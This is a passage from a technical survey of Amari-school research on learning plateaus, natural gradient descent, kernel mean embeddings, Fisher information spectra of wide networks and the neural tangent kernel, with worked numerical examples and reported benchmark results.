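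This was the first formal proof that such networks can have local minima, and it also suggested a cause of plateaus. Training falls into the stretch of minima, where the error is the same all along the line, so there is no gradient to follow out. If the network trains on one example at a time, the randomness of the updates moves it along the line until it reaches the saddles and escapes. In one simulation, a network with three hidden units started near such a minimum. Its error fell very slowly for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. This example was not typical, since A had mixed signs in many of the cases Fukumizu and Amari tried.

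Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) showed that in this model noise can itself create a plateau, where learning is much slower than in gradient descent without noise.

### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient descent treats a step as large if the parameters move a long way, even if the network's behaviour hardly changes. In 1996 Amari proposed measuring steps with the Fisher information instead. Among all small steps of the same Fisher length, the one that reduces the loss most gives the update

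θ_new = θ − ηF⁻¹∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate, F is the Fisher information matrix and ∇L is the ordinary gradient of the loss. Amari called F⁻¹∇L the natural gradient.

Estimating a coin's probability of heads, p, shows how the ordinary and natural gradients differ. Suppose half of a long run of tosses are heads, and the current estimate of p is 0.01. The ordinary gradient of the log loss is about −49.5, so a step with learning rate 1 would take p far above 1. Dividing by the Fisher information, which is about 101, gives a natural gradient of about −0.49, and the same step moves p to exactly 0.5, as it would from any starting value between 0 and 1.

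In 1998, Amari proved in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* that a network trained with the natural gradient, one example at a time, eventually estimates its parameters as accurately as the best method that uses all the examples together. He suggested more cautiously that plateaus might disappear or become less serious. Near a singular region, the Fisher information is close to zero in the directions that would separate duplicate units, so multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix turns a weak gradient in those directions into a large step.

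The method had two practical drawbacks. It required knowing how the inputs were distributed, and it required inverting an m × m matrix at every step. Amari, Park and Fukumizu (2000), in *Adaptive Method of Realizing Natural Gradient Learning for Multilayer Perceptrons*, avoided both by keeping a running estimate K of the inverse matrix and correcting it after each example. For a network with a single output f and Gaussian noise, the correction is approximately

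K_new = (1 + ε)K − ε(K∇f)(K∇f)ᵀ

where ε is a small number and ∇f is the gradient of the output. The second term shrinks K in directions about which the latest example was informative, while the factor 1 + ε lets it grow in the others. Each correction takes roughly m² operations, compared with about m³ for a standard matrix inversion.

In *Adaptive natural gradient learning algorithms for various stochastic models* (2000), Park, Amari and Fukumizu extended the method to networks with several outputs and to classification. They compared it with ordinary gradient descent on three small benchmarks: predicting a chaotic time series, sorting nine overlapping clusters of points into two classes, and identifying iris species from four measurements. The table gives averages over ten runs.

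| Task | Training cycles, ordinary gradient | Training cycles, adaptive natural gradient | Computing time relative to ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic time series | 836,480 | 502 | 6.4% |
| Nine clusters | 182,440 | 686 | 8.6% |
| Iris species | 83,586 | 108 | 9.7% |

On the time series, the natural gradient needed about 1,700 times fewer cycles, but each cycle took roughly 100 times as long, so it was only about 16 times faster. That network had just 61 parameters. On new data, the natural gradient cut the time-series error by about two-thirds but hardly changed accuracy on the two classification tasks. Park and colleagues point out that for squared error their algorithm is the same as the online Gauss–Newton method, so some of the speed was already available from an existing method.

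In 2004, Park, Murata and Amari used the network information criterion to set the strength of a complexity penalty in natural gradient training. In *Adaptive natural gradient learning algorithms for unnormalized statistical models*, Karakida, Okada and Amari later adapted the running estimate to models whose probabilities take too much computation to normalise.

### Do these plateaus matter in large networks?

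Amari, Park and Ozeki argued in 2006 that singular regions slow training even when the best network is far from them, because training can run into one on the way to that network. *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines*, which uses methods from statistical physics, reports that the delay is worst when the best network lies close to a singular region. In *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari analysed training when the best network is itself singular.

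Amari, Ozeki, Karakida and colleagues (2018) returned to these questions in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, starting with a network with two hidden units and one output. If the best network is singular, ordinary gradient descent brings the two units' incoming weights together at a rate proportional to the cube of their remaining difference. The difference therefore shrinks only as one over the square root of time, whereas with the natural gradient it shrinks exponentially. If the best network lies elsewhere, training with the natural gradient passes through the singular region without slowing down. The analysis describes the approach to a singular point but not the point itself, where the Fisher information matrix F has no inverse. Close to that point, small errors in an estimate of F can become large errors in its inverse.

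They then found that the trap generally disappears in networks with two or more outputs. With one output, two duplicate hidden units receive error signals that differ only by a constant factor, so if one signal averages zero, the other does too. With several outputs, the duplicates can split the weight to each output in different proportions. Their error signals then no longer average zero together, and training pushes the units apart.

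In a simulated network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the plateau was somewhat milder but still present, even though the network never came near the singular region. Amari and colleagues attribute the plateau to ordinary saddles with very gentle slopes, which are common when there are many parameters.

Their conclusion that large networks are free of plateaus caused by singularities goes further than their evidence, because both the calculation and the simulation involved only two hidden units. The results also do not apply to ReLU, a widely used response function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that duplicate units explain most plateaus in networks with many outputs.

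The natural gradient can still help at ordinary saddles, but the computation it requires grows quickly with the size of the network. For a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 incoming weights each, the full Fisher matrix has a trillion entries. An approximation that Takio Kurita proposed in 1994 and Yann Ollivier later developed reduces this to a billion by keeping a separate block for each unit and ignoring the links between units. Amari and colleagues argue that this approximation still speeds up training near singular regions. When two units in one layer become duplicates, the data cannot determine how a unit in the next layer should divide its incoming weight between them. The approximation keeps the link between these two weights because they belong to the same block.

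## Kernel methods and very wide neural networks

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), often infinitely long, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). A method that uses only inner products can therefore find non-linear patterns without computing the features. Fukumizu began working on kernels after leaving RIKEN and used them to compare probability distributions. Karakida and Amari arrived at a kernel by studying the Fisher information of very wide networks.

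### Representing a distribution by its average feature

Averaging φ(x) over draws from a distribution P gives a single point μ_P in the space of features, called the kernel mean embedding of P. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, credit the idea to Berlinet and Thomas-Agnan and to Smola and colleagues, not to Fukumizu. The squared distance between two embeddings is

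‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. Estimating it takes only averages over pairs of data points. Nobody has to estimate the densities, which is hard when the data have many dimensions.

Some kernels map different distributions to the same embedding. The linear kernel k(x, y) = xy has one feature, x, so the embedding is the mean. It is therefore the same for N(0,1) and N(0,4), the normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. The kernel (1 + xy)² adds x² as a feature and separates these two, but it gives N(0,1) the same embedding as a variable that takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, which has the same mean and variance.

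The kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) separates all of these. For independent draws from normal distributions with mean 0 and variances a and b, its average is 1/√(1 + a + b). The squared distance between N(0,1) and N(0,4) is therefore

1/√3 + 1/√9 − 2/√6 ≈ 0.577 + 0.333 − 0.816 = 0.094

A kernel that gives every distribution its own point is called characteristic. Earlier tests for this property were hard to apply. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, including Fukumizu, 2009) provided simpler ones, which the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) passes. The property guarantees that the distance between different distributions is not zero, but that distance may still be too small to detect in a modest sample.

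The same distance can be used to test whether two variables are independent. The test measures how far their joint distribution is from the one obtained by pairing their values at random. If the two distributions are equal, the variables are independent. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x². The correlation is zero even though x determines y. With the product of a linear kernel for x and one for y, the distance is also zero, but with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) for each variable, the squared distance is about 0.014.

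Fukumizu, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan used a related idea in 2004 to reduce the number of input variables in a prediction problem. They looked for a few combinations of the inputs such that, once these are known, the output is independent of the rest of the inputs. Their method does not assume that the relationship between the output and those combinations is linear or has any other particular form. The search can stop at a local optimum.

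### How much of this came from Amari?

According to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, Kenji Fukumizu was in Michael Jordan's laboratory at Berkeley from May 2002 to April 2003, just before the paper on reducing inputs. He then spent October 2006 to September 2007 in Bernhard Schölkopf's department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, and afterwards wrote several papers with Schölkopf and Arthur Gretton on characteristic kernels and conditional independence.

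The distance between embeddings is symmetric, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and involves neither that divergence nor the Fisher information. Amari came to this distance much later. dblp lists a 2019 paper he wrote with Jean Feydy and others on measures that lie between this distance and optimal transport, the cost of moving one distribution onto another.

Information geometry returns in Fukumizu's work on exponential families with infinitely many parameters. *Efficient and principled score estimation with Nyström kernel exponential families* (2017) credits these families to Canu and Smola in 2006 and to Fukumizu in 2009. They have the form

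p_f(x) = q₀(x) exp(f(x) − A(f))

where q₀ is a fixed density, f is any suitable function built from the kernel's features, and A(f) makes the total probability one. This resembles the log-linear model that Nakahara and Amari used for nerve cells, but with a function in place of a short list of coefficients. With a suitable kernel, the family can come arbitrarily close to a very wide class of continuous densities.

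The mean embedding is part of this geometry because it is the gradient of A. If f changes by a small function g, A(f) changes by the average of g under p_f, which is the inner product of g with the mean embedding of p_f. In terms of dual flatness, exponential lines are straight in the coordinate f, and mixture lines are straight in the coordinate given by the mean embedding. The second derivative of A is the covariance of the features, which is the Fisher information.

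This also shows why maximum likelihood fails here. The solution would need a mean embedding equal to the average feature of the sample. If the kernel is characteristic, only the empirical distribution, which puts all its probability on the observed points, has that embedding. No density in the family matches it, so the fit needs a penalty or some other restriction.

A(f) is a further obstacle because computing it requires integrating over all possible data. *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013), which Bharath Sriperumbudur wrote with Fukumizu and others, avoids the integral by score matching, which fits the slope of log p_f(x) as x varies. A(f) drops out because it does not depend on x. *Kernel Exponential Family Estimation via Doubly Dual Embedding* (2018) criticizes the method's computational demands, since it needs first and second derivatives of the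 kernel for every dimension of every data point. With 1,000 points in ten dimensions, the resulting linear system has 10,000 unknowns. Fukumizu returned to these families in a paper for the journal issue that, as Matsuzoe explains, marked Amari's 88th birthday.

### The Fisher matrix of a wide random network

Karakida began with a more practical concern, the shape of the error surface in deep networks. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, first released in 2018, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) studied networks with random weights, as before training. Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of units in the preceding layer. The inputs are also random, and the width of every hidden layer is proportional to a large number M. The calculation treats the weights that carry signals forward as independent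 of those that carry errors back, although they are the same weights. Greg Yang later justified this assumption for a broad class of networks.

For a network with C outputs and T training examples, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix satisfy

mean = Cκ₁/M

largest = α(κ₂(T − 1)/T + κ₁/T)M

where α depends on the relative widths of the layers, and κ₁ and κ₂ come from a short calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. As the network widens, the average eigenvalue approaches zero while the largest grows without limit. Most changes to the parameters hardly affect the output, but a few affect it enormously.

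A ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has about two million parameters. With the variances that Karakida and colleagues chose for their ReLU experiments, and 100 training examples, the formulas give a mean eigenvalue of 0.0016 and a largest eigenvalue of about 830. At most 100 eigenvalues can be nonzero, because 100 gradients span at most 100 directions. The other 99 are about 23 each.

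The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. Near a minimum with zero error, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the deviation along a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, the deviation grows. With momentum μ, a term that carries over part of the previous step, convergence requires

η < 2(1 + μ)/λ_max

For the example network without momentum, the limit is about 0.0024, and doubling the width halves it.

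The formulas matched the eigenvalues of simulated networks with three different response functions. Karakida and colleagues then trained networks of various widths at many learning rates. On artificial data, training diverged above the predicted limit. Some narrow networks also diverged below it, but this became rarer as width increased. The limit also worked well for one pass through MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The theory does not guarantee this, since it assumes that the trained weights have the same statistics as random ones.

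### Two matrices with the same eigenvalues

Two million parameters give a Fisher matrix with four trillion entries, but a much smaller matrix contains the same non-zero eigenvalues. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output, one row for each of N training examples. For squared error, the Fisher matrix F and a second matrix Θ are

F = JᵀJ/N and Θ = JJᵀ/N

F has a row for each parameter, and Θ has a row for each example. If Fv = λv and λ is not zero, multiplying both sides by J gives Θ(Jv) = λ(Jv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of Θ. The same argument works in reverse. For one example with gradient (3, 4), F has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16) and eigenvalues 25 and 0, and Θ is the single number 3² + 4² = 25.

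Karakida and colleagues called Θ the dual matrix and used it to derive the largest eigenvalue. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and showed that it governs training. A small step of gradient descent changes the errors on the training examples, f − y, according to

(f − y)_new = (I − ηΘ)(f − y)

Θ changes during training in a finite network but keeps its initial value in the infinite-width limit, where tiny changes to a very large number of weights are enough to fit the data. The network then behaves like a linear model in its parameters, and the eigenvalues of Θ determine how fast it learns. In the example network, a learning rate of 1/830 removes the error along the leading direction in one step. It removes less than 3% per step along each of the other 99 directions, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes about 160 steps.

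Nagaoka and Murata came back to this subject together in 2025. With them, Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, worked out which functions belong to the largest eigenvalues. Their network has one hidden layer with random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the output weights. For 100 normally distributed inputs, their formulas give approximately these values:

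| Function of the inputs | Number of functions | Eigenvalue of each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input vector | 1 | 16 | 32% |
| Single inputs | 100 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Quadratic functions divided by the length | 5,049 | 0.0016 | 16% |
| All others | Infinitely many | Far smaller | 2% |

The number of examples needed to learn a function accurately is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Learning a quadratic function therefore takes about 160 times as many examples as learning a single input. Takeuchi and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for simple functions, which a learner needs in some form to generalise.

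### When a cheap approximation is as fast as the exact method

For a very wide network with squared error, the natural gradient replaces Θ in the training equation with the identity matrix, so every part of the error shrinks at the same rate and a learning rate of 1 removes it all in one step. F has no inverse here, so the method inverts it only in the directions where it is not zero. In *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, Karakida and Osawa (2020) asked which approximations to F keep this fast convergence.

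One common approximation keeps a separate block for each layer and ignores the links between layers. Each layer's update would correct the whole error by itself, so in a network with L layers the combined update is L times too large. Dividing the learning rate by L fixes this and makes training as fast as with the exact method. In an experiment on 100 images of the digits 0 and 7, with layers of 4,096 units, training closely followed the theory and was faster than ordinary gradient descent at its best learning rate.

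Keeping more of the matrix can make training less stable. When Karakida and Osawa added the links between neighbouring layers to the approximate matrix, a four-layer network trained well, but with five layers the matrix had no inverse and training diverged unless they added a carefully chosen damping term. K-FAC, a widely used method that builds each layer's block from two smaller matrices, trained networks with one output as fast as the exact matrix did, under some conditions on the inputs.

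Kurita's approximation, which uses a separate block for each unit, also keeps the full speed, although the proof relies on the same kind of independence assumption as the Fisher calculation. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, had already defended it by arguing that the entries outside the blocks shrink as the network widens. They recognised a gap in that argument, because a row can contain n entries of size 1/√n, whose squares add up to 1, so neglecting them can greatly change the inverse. Karakida and Osawa's result is stronger because it concerns the training itself. Approximations that keep only one number per parameter did not pass their test, and should be faster than ordinary gradient descent but slower than the exact method.

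The approximations reach different parameters and make different predictions on new data. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their accuracy was similar, and none was consistently the most accurate.

### Does the natural gradient predict better?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the training method determines which fit it reaches. In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in linear regression. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest parameters. The natural gradient finds the fit with the smallest average squared output if its Fisher matrix is computed from the whole population of inputs. If the matrix is computed only from the training inputs, the natural gradient reaches the same fit as ordinary gradient descent.

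For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs by θ₁ and θ₂ and adds the results. Across the population, the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 9 and 1. The only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1, so any θ₁ and θ₂ that add up to 1 will fit it. Ordinary gradient descent converges to (0.5, 0.5), while natural gradient descent converges to (0.1, 0.9), which gives more weight to the input that varies less.

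If the true values are (0.5, 0.5), ordinary gradient descent is exactly right and the natural gradient has an average squared error of 0.4² × 9 + 0.4² × 1 = 1.6. If they are (0.1, 0.9), the natural gradient is exactly right and ordinary gradient descent has an average squared error of 1.6. If the training output is wrong by ε, this adds 2.5ε² to the squared error of ordinary gradient descent, on average over the sign of ε, but only 0.9ε² to that of the natural gradient.

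Amari and colleagues proved the general version for large problems. Among a broad class of methods, the natural gradient is the least sensitive to noise in the outputs, and it tends to help when the model cannot represent the true function. Ordinary gradient descent does better when the outputs are clean and the true coefficients are of similar size. Since nobody knows the true coefficients in advance, no method is always best, and a compromise between natural and ordinary gradient descent can do better than either.

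They found the same patterns in small ReLU networks trained on image data, where they estimated the population Fisher matrix from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. With fewer images, the results moved towards those of ordinary gradient descent. They caution that findings from linear and kernel models do not always carry over to neural networks.

### What infinite width leaves out

The main reason for that caution is that this theory does not account for feature learning. In Karakida and Osawa's setting, moving the parameters a fixed distance changes the network's gradients by order 1/√M. At infinite width the gradients do not change at all, so training never alters which inputs the network treats as similar. The table above shows the consequence. A fixed kernel gives all 5,049 quadratic functions the same eigenvalue, even if the output depends on the square of a single combination of 100 inputs.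 A network that adjusts its hidden weights could instead turn them towards that combination.

One reply is that the problem comes from how the theory scales the network, not from infinite width. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu found a different way to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width, so that features keep changing even in the limit. Satoki Ishikawa and Karakida extended this to K-FAC and a related method in 2024, and reported better predictions as well as settings that transfer from narrow networks to wide ones. In 2025, with Rio Yokota, they applied it to methods that train each layer on its own local target. This work lacks the fixed kernel's simple training equation, so it helps more with choosing settings than with predicting what a network will finally learn.

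Researchers still know little about how the natural gradient and related methods affect the features a network learns. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports that rescaling the gradient in the first layer changes how the network measures similarity between inputs. Performance on data unlike the training set improved when the rescaling favoured features that stay reliable across settings over those that happened to correlate with the answer.

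The fixed kernel is still useful for understanding networks that change little during training. In *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), physicists use it to analyse a network that infers the proton's internal structure from scattering experiments. They also describe training in geometric terms inspired by Amari's field, information geometry, but only as an intuitive picture and not yet as a rigorous theory.
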